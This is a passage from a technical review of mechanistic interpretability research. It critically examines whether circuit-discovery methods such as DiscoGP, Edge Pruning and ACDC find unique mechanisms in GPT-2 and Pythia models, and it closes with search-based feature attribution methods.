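- *Sparsity* is the average of σ(l), the expected share of edges that are on.
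- *Completeness* concerns the rest of the model after someone removes the circuit. It is lowest when the rest gives every candidate answer the same probability, as a guess would.

The coefficients λs and λc set how much the last two parts matter. DiscoGP can also switch off individual weights inside components, but the experiments below switch off only edges. Yu and colleagues use the term "sheaf" for a subgraph that can do the task with everything else set to zero. A sheaf is still a circuit in the sense used so far.

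### How the start chooses between substitutes

Suppose heads A and B are perfect substitutes, and a and b are the probabilities that their switches are on. The task fails only if both are off, which happens with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). If each head costs 0.3 to keep, then

loss = (1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.3 × (a + b)

If a starts at 0.8 and b at 0.6, raising a reduces the chance of failure at a rate of 1 − b = 0.4, which is more than the penalty of 0.3, so a rises. Raising b reduces it at a rate of only 1 − a = 0.2, so b falls. The gap widens until A is on and B is off. Swapping the starting values leaves B on and A off, with the same loss of 0.3. This search keeps the head that started with the higher value, whereas a greedy search would keep the head it tested last.

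The number of heads that survive depends on the weights of the loss terms. If the penalty per head were above 1, training would switch both off. A completeness term also changes the result, because when the circuit contains only A, the rest of the model still has B and still works. If the penalty for leaving out a working substitute is above 0.3, the best circuit contains both heads. In principle, a completeness loss should therefore prevent a search from returning only one of two interchangeable routes.

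### Penalising edges that an earlier circuit used

Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, wanted to know how different two good circuits could be. They first ran DiscoGP as usual to get a circuit R. They then searched again with an extra term in the loss:

overlap loss = (sum of σ(l) over the edges in R) / (number of edges in the model)

The sparsity penalty already applies to every edge, so this term gives the edges in R a larger penalty than the others. The search will still use an edge from R if the loss of fidelity or completeness without it would outweigh that penalty.

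On the IOI task, this produced two circuits that chose the right name on every prompt:

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either one, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many. They say this pair overlapped the least of any they found. On eight other benchmarks, covering grammar and docstring completion, the paired circuits overlapped by 5.1–11.0% and were at least 91% accurate.

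The circuits differ much less in their components than in their edges. The two IOI circuits had a component overlap of 64%, but random sets of the same size would overlap by about 54%, because each circuit used about 70% of all the components. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components. Some of that difference may be superficial. A later head can often get the same information about a name directly from the token embedding or from a component that has already processed it, so two different edges may carry the same information.

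### Twenty circuits for one task

The team also collected 20 circuits per task, once with random starts alone and once with the overlap penalty. "Random starts" covers both the initial values of the switches and the noise during training. For IOI, the number of edges common to all the circuits fell as the collection grew:

| Circuits so far | Shared by all, random starts | In any, random starts | Shared by all, with penalty | In any, with penalty |
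|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 64 | 3,089 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 16 | 23 | 5,989 | 11 | 6,732 |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 | 11 | 7,382 |

The worst of the 20 circuits had an accuracy of 99.7% with random starts and 98.8% with the penalty, and none had more than 1,134 edges. Poor circuits therefore can't explain the variation here, though they might have in the experiment where the team changed ACDC's testing order.

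Chen and colleagues summarise the last row by dividing the number of edges shared by all circuits by the number found in at least one. This gives 0.30% with random starts and 0.15% with the penalty, which they treat as negligible. But the ratio can only fall or stay level as circuits are added, so it reveals little about how much a typical pair overlaps. The first two circuits from random starts overlapped by 18.5%, sharing 292 edges when about 27 would be expected by chance.

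Other comparisons with chance also suggest that the circuits have a lot of structure in common. If the 20 circuits from random starts had been random sets of the same average size, they would have covered about 15,000 edges instead of 6,560, and no edge would have appeared in all 20. With the penalty, the shared set stopped shrinking after the sixteenth of the 20 circuits. The paper's main text says that the circuits do not converge on a common core, but its appendix describes the shared edges as "highly robust or essentially indispensable", which fits the numbers better.

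Random starts alone would have missed much of the variety. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher who tried only a few starts could mistake an overlap of about 20% for stability. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the penalty again reduced the number of shared edges, from 50 to 39 on IOI, though these circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy.

### How the loss changes the overlap

DiscoGP rewards a circuit for giving the right answer, while Edge Pruning normally rewards it for matching the model's whole output distribution. To isolate the effect of this difference, Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with each kind of loss from several random starts. In every run, removed edges carried corrupted values.

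| Task and loss | Lowest overlap of any pair | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, right answer only | 0.064 | 320 | 35 | 98.7% |
| IOI, whole distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 226 | 97.0% |
| Docstring, right answer only | 0.109 | 1,749 | 329 | 99.8% |
| Docstring, whole distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 1,570 | 88.3% |

On IOI, edges found in every circuit made up 45% of the average circuit with the broader loss and 11% with the narrower one. Larger circuits share more edges by chance, but at these sizes the overlap expected by chance is less than 0.06 in every row.

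Chen and colleagues think the higher overlap is a false sign of stability, because matching the whole distribution forces a circuit to keep edges unrelated to the task. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the DiscoGP paper, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that a circuit for one task shouldn't be penalized for failing at others. The broader loss also produced larger circuits that were worse at the task, which supports this view.

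However, the same numbers could also be explained by the loss. More circuits can satisfy a loss that scores only the right answer, because it ignores errors on every other token. Matching the whole distribution rules out many of these circuits. Which loss is better depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The narrower loss is enough to study how the model chooses between John and Mary, but to explain why it writes a name at all instead of "the" or "him", the circuit also has to match the model's probabilities for the other tokens.

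### A circuit with three edges

If circuits can differ so much, they might still share a small core that does the essential work. Chen and colleagues looked for one by taking the edges common to many IOI circuits and keeping only those on a path from input to output. With 11 edges left, this core still chose the right name on more than 90% of prompts. They then tested its subsets exhaustively and found a circuit with only three edges:

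1. from the input to the first MLP
2. from the first MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10
3. from that head to the output

With every other edge at zero, these three edges scored 86.7%.

The paper doesn't explain how three edges can do this, but their layout suggests an answer. None of them reaches the head's query or key, which determine which tokens it attends to. The query and key are therefore the same at every position, so the head must spread its attention evenly over the whole prompt. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), this is a "negative head", which suppresses tokens the model is already predicting. If it lowers the logit of every name it attends to, it lowers the logit of a name that occurs twice about twice as much as that of a name that occurs once. The right answer in IOI is always the name that occurs once, so the circuit would favor it by lowering the wrong name's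 logit more.

If this is correct, the circuit solves the task in a way that the full model does not. In a normal run, the head's query and key are working, and it mainly attends to the correct name, which the model is about to predict, and lowers that name's logit. In the three-edge circuit, the same head would instead produce the correct answer. A researcher could check this by comparing where the head attends in the normal run and in the circuit.

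### Is any edge indispensable?

Chen and colleagues say that none of the three edges is individually indispensable. They cut them from the otherwise intact model and measured accuracy:

| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The single cuts support the claim for the full model. The paper also says that removing one edge "within the three-edge sheaf" leaves performance essentially unchanged. The table includes no test of that, and it can't be true, because the three edges form a chain and removing any one of them stops all information about the prompt from reaching the output.

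The table doesn't fit a simple chain in the full model either. In a chain, cutting any one edge stops the signal, so it should do as much damage as cutting all three. If other routes could replace the chain, cutting all three should do little harm. Instead, the model behaves as if it needed any two of the three edges, which is strange for edges that follow one another.

The second and third edges show the problem most clearly. Once the third edge is cut, the head can affect the answer only through the few components after it. Cutting the second edge then removes just one part of what the head copies, yet accuracy falls from 99.8% to 31.6%. Self-repair might contribute, since *Copy Suppression* reports that another negative head, in layer 11, often takes over when this one is disabled. But self-repair would not explain why all the double cuts give almost the same score.

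The 31% score is also odd, because guessing would give 50%. The damaged model scores the wrong name higher on most prompts, and the paper doesn't identify what pushes it towards the repeated name. Repeating the cuts with corrupted values instead of zeros, and recording both names' logits, would show whether the effect comes from the model or from the form of ablation.

Whatever the cause, the table shows that a circuit needs at least two of the three edges, but no particular one. Testing edges one at a time can miss a necessary group, just as testing heads one at a time misses backup heads. Two other results in the paper also point to a necessary group. When the team removed the three edges from IOI circuits it had already found, the circuits' average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When the team instead prohibited the three edges during the search, DiscoGP could not find an IOI circuit with an accuracy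 above 80%.

Chen and colleagues reply that circuits can avoid the core once the IOI task is split in two by the order of the names. The answer is the first name in prompts like "John and Mary … Mary gave a drink to" and the second in prompts like "Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to". For each order separately, DiscoGP found accurate circuits without the three edges, using less than 3.5% of the model.

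But splitting the task also makes it easier. When the answer is always the first name, a circuit can get every prompt right by copying that name, without detecting which name occurs twice. The same shortcut works when the answer is always the second name. These circuits may avoid the core because they no longer have to solve IOI. Testing each one on prompts in the other order would show whether it relies on a shortcut.

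### A counting argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues propose the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which states that a model contains many faithful circuits for a given task and that these circuits barely overlap. To support it theoretically, they treat a circuit's effect as the sum of its edges' effects. Suppose four edges add 3, 5, 6 and 2 to the right name's lead. The first two and the last two both add up to 8, so two circuits with no edges in common have the same effect. With more edges, the number of possible sums grows quickly, and matches become more likely.

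The proof makes this precise in three steps:

1. Each edge gets a list of numbers, one for each logit on each prompt, that records how much it contributes. A circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists.
2. The proof rounds these sums to a grid, which sorts the circuits into boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits share a box and have nearly the same effect. If a box is crowded enough, some pair in it must also have a low overlap.
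3. If the full model's answer leads every other token by at least γ, and a circuit changes each logit by less than γ/2, the circuit gives the same answer as the model.

The proof relies on several assumptions, including that the effects of edges on the logits add up almost exactly. This is usually a fair approximation for small changes, but switching off 97% of the edges to isolate a circuit is far from a small change. The proof also leaves out layer normalisation.

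A more serious gap lies between the second and third steps. Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but they are faithful only if they also stay close to the full model. The proof assumes this of every circuit it considers, which is most of what it had to prove.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and MLP, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and 2^156 possible circuits. Each number in the list at least doubles the number of boxes. Even if the list includes only the two names' logits for each prompt, 78 prompts produce 156 numbers and at least 2^156 boxes, so the argument can't guarantee a match with 78 or more prompts. Finer rounding or more logits would lower this limit.

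The hypothesis may still be true. Matching circuits can exist without a theorem that guarantees them, and the experiments found circuits that give the same answers. But the theorem adds little to the experiments. Under it, low-overlap circuits are faithful if their effects match and stay close to the model's, and it doesn't show that a trained transformer meets those conditions.

### Many masks or many mechanisms?

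The experiments show that GPT-2 small can choose the right name almost perfectly under many different masks. Chen and colleagues also claim that the different circuits, unlike backup heads, are already present and active when the model runs normally. A mask that works in isolation is weak evidence that the model normally uses the circuit it selects.

Accuracy on IOI is a lenient test because a circuit only has to rank the correct name above the other one. It can pass by a tiny margin, or while ranking hundreds of unrelated tokens above both names. Mask training can adjust more than 32,000 switches to meet this criterion, so it may be assembling a solution from the model's parts instead of finding one that the model uses. Training masks on a copy of the model with random weights would help measure how much accuracy the search can produce when there is no learned mechanism to find.

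Zero ablation makes this problem worse. When 97% of the edges are set to zero, the remaining components receive inputs unlike any they had in training, and the three-edge circuit shows how differently a head might then behave. Yu and colleagues defend zeros because they think corrupted values leave too much information in place. They found that on IOI, the values carried by edges on clean and corrupted prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. But the small remaining difference identifies the names. An edge with a corrupted value mostly keeps what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next.

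The choice of ablation also affects comparisons between methods. Yu and colleagues set removed edges to zero and compared circuits containing 2–3.5% of the edges. They report IOI accuracies of 100% for DiscoGP, 52% for ACDC and 58% for EAP. ACDC and EAP were designed for other kinds of ablation, and *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that DiscoGP's use of zero ablation limits direct comparison.

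However, the artificial state created by setting most of the model to zero can't fully explain why many different masks work. Edge Pruning used corrupted values instead of zeros and still produced two accurate IOI circuits with an overlap of only 0.064.

The 11 shared edges are stronger evidence against separate mechanisms. They appear in all 20 circuits found with the penalty, and they alone are enough to score above 90%. The average circuit has about 917 other edges, which together raise accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these edges may be noise. If most are, the circuits overlap little because each contains the same small working part plus different unnecessary edges. To rule this out, the team would need to remove every unnecessary edge from each circuit before comparing them. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with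 different structures can implement the same computation.

The completeness results are also hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. Circuit 1 contains only 96 of circuit 2's 1,289 edges, so removing circuit 1 leaves about 93% of circuit 2 in place. If circuit 2 were independent, the model should still work, but its accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or circuit 2 works only when most of the other edges are off, in which case it could not do the task by itself under normal conditions.

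The first possibility is at least plausible, because cutting two or three core edges also ruins the full model's performance. If it is right, a circuit can pass the completeness test by including a bottleneck, even if it omits some of the routes through that bottleneck. Chen and colleagues could test this by running the 96 shared edges alone.

Chen and colleagues do not think their results invalidate circuit discovery. They argue that each circuit is meaningful and has a causal effect, but that researchers should describe it as one of many valid ways to perform the task rather than as the mechanism. They expect the model's actual computation to be denser than any single circuit, with many partly redundant routes that compete and combine.

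That advice is sound even if the stronger claim is wrong, since a single run of DiscoGP doesn't identify a unique set of edges. To show that the model uses both circuits, researchers would have to intervene in normal runs. They could replace the values of the edges found only in circuit 1 with those from a prompt with the other answer, measure how far the logit difference moves, and then do the same for circuit 2. If both changes moved the logit difference substantially, the model would be using both sets of edges. If one had no effect, the model would not be using that circuit's extra edges, at least for this task, even though the search could.

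## Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Mask training produced accurate IOI circuits with few edges in common, but low overlap alone could not show whether the model has several mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this more directly. They changed only the words in the prompts, collected the circuits that ACDC returned, and checked whether each circuit also worked on the other circuits' prompts. They call the result phantom specialisation because the circuits look specialised for particular words, but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

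### One task, five kinds of prompt

In the copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. It must then output the target word. In the corrupted prompt, five unrelated words replace the repeated ones, so the model cannot tell which word to copy.

All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, which group words by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. The bands are centred on about 2, 8, 29 and 100 occurrences per million tokens. Each contains 703 lower-case words with the same mix of word lengths. A control condition draws from all four bands and picks common words more often.

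The team made three independent draws of words and prompts for each condition and ran ACDC on each draw. Across five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits. They used the control condition to choose one pruning threshold per model, so the threshold can't explain differences between bands.

The four larger models solved at least 92.9% of the prompts in every band, and each of their circuits kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy. Pythia-70M solved only 30–67%, so its results are harder to interpret.

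### How much the circuits differed

The repeat draws show how much circuits vary when word frequency stays the same:

| Model | Average edges | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 409 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 1,407 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 3,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 915 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,277 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

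In Pythia-1.4B, an overlap of 0.366 between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit of equal size means that they share about 54% of their edges. Two circuits from the same frequency band share only about 56%. A researcher who compared just one rare-word circuit with one common-word circuit might therefore wrongly conclude that word frequency changes almost half of the mechanism.

The small gap between the two columns is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency has some effect on which edges ACDC keeps. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also tended to have more edges. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits averaged 2,567 edges in the rarest band and 2,024 in the most common one.

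### Testing circuits on other bands

On average, the circuits worked only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on their own band than on others, a much smaller advantage than specialised circuits should have. They also worked equally well on prompts from another draw of the same band.

The team called the edges found in all five conditions the universal core. In Pythia-1.4B, this core scored only 12% by itself, while complete circuits averaged 88%. Adding one band's extra edges to the core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by an average of 73.3 points on the others. Dividing the second number by the first gives a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency was 81% for Pythia-70M and 93–96% for the other three models. Adding the same number of random edges instead raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

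Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in every model the improvement equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuits, so the added set probably included every edge outside the core, many of which other bands' circuits also contain. If so, the test shows that complete circuits transfer well, but provides less evidence about the edges unique to one band.

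Other results suggest that those unique edges matter little. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three draws, and they scored 0% by themselves. In all models above 70M, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the complete circuits, so the accuracy doesn't depend on edges found in only one or two.

The universal core also contains the known parts of the copying mechanism. Previous-token heads record which word precedes each word, and induction heads use that record to find the word to copy. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend to the answer as induction heads are expected to are in the core.

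### Where the circuits were not fully interchangeable

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on prompts from the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on prompts from the rarer ones. Circuits from the rarer bands scored 80% and 86% on their own prompts, so the common-word circuits lacked something needed for rarer words.

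The team attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Rare words may therefore need more of the same mechanism rather than a different one, though a common-word circuit would still be a poor substitute for a rare-word one.

The team also argues that the small same-band advantage comes from resample ablation, because the advantage disappears with zero ablation. This evidence is weak for the three largest models, because with zero ablation the added edges improved their accuracy by less than half a point, which left almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the same-band advantage in these models was 5 to 7 points, larger than with resample ablation, although it was not statistically significant. The data therefore don't rule out a small amount of real specialisation.

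### Swapping internal states between bands

Another test used the full models, so errors in ACDC's circuits could not affect it. The team inserted the residual stream from the last position of one prompt into a run on a prompt from another band. If the bands share an internal format, the model should output the first prompt's target.

In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, to within 0.4 percentage points.

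However, these results come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was usually near the end, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then, the stream may already contain the finished answer, and moving it to another prompt would work even if the model had computed it differently in each band. The test is good evidence that the bands encode the answer in the same way, but weaker evidence that they compute it the same way. Swapping between bands at earlier layers would be more informative.

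The one clear difference in processing was that the models' predictions, which the team decoded layer by layer, settled later for rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, they settled about seven layers later, out of 24. The team could not identify the cause.

### A control with two real mechanisms

These tests would mean little if they always showed circuits to be interchangeable. To check whether they do, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt set the rule. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the context and look up the answer in a table memorised during training.

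Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, switching off the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while switching off the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The team used only these six, in which the two rules clearly depended on different components.

Here the tests did find a difference, with an average overlap of 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. A circuit used on the wrong rule scored 58%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. Transfer efficiency was about −6%, so one rule's extra edges did not help with the other rule.

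This makes it unlikely that the frequency bands use completely separate mechanisms that the tests missed. It is less informative about partial differences, because the team selected models in which the two routes were easy to separate. Each edge in the circuits also covers every word position, so the circuits can't be used to tell whether two bands use the same edge at different positions.

### The same pattern in subject–verb agreement

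The team repeated the main comparisons on prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model has to choose "are" over "is". They varied the frequency of the nouns and extracted another 75 circuits. They could match only three frequency bands for word length, so they used those in the main analysis.

Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeat draws within one band. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap was 0.54 across bands and 0.59 within a band. In Pythia-410M, it was slightly higher across bands than within one. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model, including Pythia-70M.

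Only Pythia-410M had a statistically significant same-band advantage, of 1.9 percentage points. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference between the two directions of transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the view that the imbalance in the copying task came from circuit size. The team did not repeat the swaps of internal states, so the evidence here is narrower.

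### How source-level evaluation rescues a broken circuit

The results above use edge-level evaluation, in which only the circuit's own edges carry clean values. Source-level evaluation is more permissive, because a component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies use source-level evaluation.

The earlier example of a circuit with dead ends shows the difference. Its network has two heads, A and B, but the search selected only the edge from the input to A and the edge from B to the output:

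| Edge | Selected | Edge level | Source level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| A to output | No | Corrupted | Corrupted |
| Input to B | No | Corrupted | Clean |
| B to output | Yes | Clean | Clean |

This circuit can't do the task at edge level. At source level, the input keeps both its outgoing edges because the search selected one of them, so the prompt can reach the output through B, using an edge that the search left out.

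This problem is worse in large graphs. In Pythia-1.4B, 80,581 edges leave 409 sources, or about 197 each, so selecting a single edge can restore nearly 200 others. The universal core in that model scored 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, an increase of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in Pythia-70M.

The 85-point figure applies to the universal core, which is deliberately incomplete. Complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B averaged 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have raised their average by at most 12 points. But source-level evaluation would make it hard to tell the core from a complete circuit, and it would make two circuits look identical if they used different edges from the same components.

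### Thousands of defensible analyses of one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Ajay Pravin Mahale, August 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who had to document the same model under the European Union's AI Act would describe it the same way. The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, with gradient-based searches instead of ACDC.

It varied seven choices, using only options from published implementations:

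- seven search objectives
- seven forms of ablation
- four ways of corrupting the prompts
- four measures of circuit quality
- three thresholds for an acceptable circuit
- two versions of the prompts
- five random seeds, which determined the sample of prompts

Every run with one search objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program wrote a statement of each circuit's size and which part of the model contained most of it.

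Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of analyses) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small circuit in the late layers. Fixing the quality measure, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced disagreement only to 59%.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38%, so the searches found some real structure, but two analysts could still place the behaviour in different parts of the model.

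Differences in size also explain much of the low overlap between the circuits, which had a median overlap of 4%. About a third of the circuits had ten edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. In 47% of all pairs, the larger circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the smaller one, so their overlap could be at most 4%.

### Were those circuits really doing different things?

Mahale considers phantom specialisation the strongest objection to the study and tests it by checking whether circuits get the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts. To allow for agreement by chance, the study uses Cohen's kappa:

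kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.015, so Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

Kappa is a poor test of this when circuits are very accurate. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and make their mistakes on different prompts. They agree on 90% of prompts, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa is about −0.05 even though both circuits are accurate.

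Low accuracy is a simpler explanation for a kappa near zero among the least accurate circuits. The smallest averaged 51% accuracy, barely better than guessing, so their disagreement means little. More than half of the circuits in the study also came from a quality measure called comprehensiveness, which scores how much damage removing a circuit causes, rather than how well the circuit works by itself.

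The choice of prompts may have lowered kappa further. The random seeds selected the prompts, so about four-fifths of the pairs came from different prompt samples. If Mahale matched results by their place in the list, the comparison was between answers to unrelated prompts, and kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did. Mahale reports kappa for each circuit size but not for pairs with the same seed, and the same-seed figure would help rule this out.

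Kappa was also low in the 75-circuit study. In its four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands. Circuits from the same band are unlikely to have less in common than circuits from different bands, so this comparison may also have matched different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat the low values as evidence that errors vary between runs, while Mahale treats a similar value as evidence of different functions.

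### Why the two studies do not directly conflict

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, keeping the search method, ablation and threshold fixed for each model. Mahale changed both the search and the definition of a good circuit. Changing the form of ablation can change the circuit even if the model has only one mechanism.

All the copying circuits except those for Pythia-70M reproduced most of the model's accuracy, whereas the IOI circuits' accuracy ranged from near chance to 95%. Only the copying study tested whether circuits worked under each other's conditions and whether they shared a sufficient core.

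Both main findings can therefore be true. Circuits that differ when only the inputs change may share a mechanism, and an analyst's choice of settings can still change which part of the model the analysis identifies as responsible. *Explanation Multiplicity* does not show that GPT-2 small has thousands of mechanisms for IOI, nor does the copying study show that a circuit would stay the same if the researcher changed the ablation or the quality measure.

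A fairer comparison would use only the accurate circuits from Mahale's study, group them by size, run them on identical prompts, and look for a shared core. Mahale also planned a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the copying study, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### A disagreement about the same neurons

*Explanation Multiplicity* also mentions two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about one behaviour. The example comes from *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which identifies the papers and uses the case to argue for common standards.

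Both papers studied the same kind of small network, one that learns to combine permutations (ways of reordering a list). Applying one permutation after another gives a third, which the network has to output. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded instead that its neurons sort permutations into sets, such as all those that move item 1 to place 5, and use these sets to rule out wrong answers.

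*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both papers had correctly described individual neurons, but that neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The two explanations were incomplete descriptions of the same parts of the network, whereas the circuits in the other two studies came from searches that selected different parts.

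The team tested explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. Their combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the explanation based on sets gave no guarantee for any of them. Many of the networks without a useful guarantee did not fit the combined explanation, so networks trained on the same task may need different explanations.

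They also repeated the interventions that Stander's team had used to support the set-based explanation, this time on a network where that explanation could not be true. The results again pointed toward it, so an explanation can pass an intervention test and still be wrong.

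## Choosing the input features that explain a prediction

Besides searching for circuits inside a network, researchers can search for the input features, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image, that account for one prediction. An input with n features has 2^n subsets of features, so researchers again need search methods, and the order in which they search again affects the answer.

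### Four words and two explanations

A set of features is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from those features alone. It is necessary if removing it changes the prediction.

Suppose a classifier reads the review "not bad, never dull" and calls it positive as long as both words of either phrase are present. Greedy deletion tests each word once and removes it if the prediction stays positive:

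| Step | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removes "not" | Removes "dull" |
| 2 | Removes "bad" | Removes "never" |
| 3 | Keeps "never" | Keeps "bad" |
| 4 | Keeps "dull" | Keeps "not" |
| Result | "never dull" | "not bad" |

Both sets of words are sufficient for the prediction, and removing any word from either set would make it insufficient, but the two sets have no words in common. As with circuits, removing items in different orders can also leave sets of different sizes.

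In the original review, neither phrase is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. A necessary set must include at least one word from each phrase, such as "not" and "never". No single word is necessary, so a method that removes one word at a time would give all four words a score of zero. Tests that remove one head at a time miss backup heads for the same reason.

### Scoring words compared with searching for sets

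Many methods score each word separately and report the words with the highest scores. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared such methods with explicit searches for a good set. They used classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards, and judged each explanation by two measures:

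- *Sufficiency* is the confidence the model loses when it sees only the chosen words. Lower is better, and a negative score means that the model became more confident.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the confidence it loses when the chosen words are missing. Higher is better.

They averaged each measure over sets containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. These were the main methods:

- *LIME* hides random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The weights of the linear model are the words' scores.
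- *Integrated gradients*, the technique that EAP-IG borrows, averages gradients between a blank input and the real one.
- *Random search* tries random sets of the right size and keeps the best.
- *Parallel local search* starts from ten random sets. It repeatedly changes each set, usually by swapping a chosen word for an unchosen one, and keeps the change only if the score improves.

Each method could use up to 1,000 forward and backward passes through the model. The table shows the results, in percentage points of confidence, for two of the six datasets. SNLI inputs are about 24 words long, while BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about passages of about 120 words.

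| Method | SNLI, sufficiency | SNLI, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 34.0 | 20.8 | 16.8 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 82.2 | 2.2 | 52.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 87.4 | −0.6 | 55.8 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 88.0 | −1.2 | 72.8 |

Random search did nearly as well as local search on the short inputs, but on the longer ones it fell 17 points behind in comprehensiveness. Local search was the only method that consistently beat random search across the datasets.

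For 500 very short film-review sentences, Hase and colleagues could also test every possible set. Local search came within 0.01 points of the best possible score, while LIME fell about three to four points short. These sentences were easy to search because a ten-word sentence has only 252 subsets of five words, so 1,000 passes are enough to try them all. A 120-word passage has about 3.7 billion subsets of six words, and local search may still be far from the best one there.

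The compute budget also favoured the search methods, which could use 1,000 passes for each of the four set sizes, while LIME used one ranking for all four. When Hase and colleagues equalised the totals by giving the searches 250 passes per size, search won 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won eight, seven of them on comprehensiveness. In both versions, the searches also had the advantage of directly optimising the measure used to evaluate them.

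### Inputs unlike anything in training

Both measures depend on how the model responds to inputs with many words hidden. These inputs are out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on single words. Hiding the only word leaves a blank token that the classifier never saw in training. The prediction used to calculate the word's importance score therefore depends largely on things like the classifier's random starting weights.

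The method used to hide words also matters, as the form of ablation does for circuits. With BERT on film reviews, replacing words with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the same words with BERT's mask token.

To reduce the problem, the team trained a second set of models on both ordinary inputs and copies with random words hidden. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

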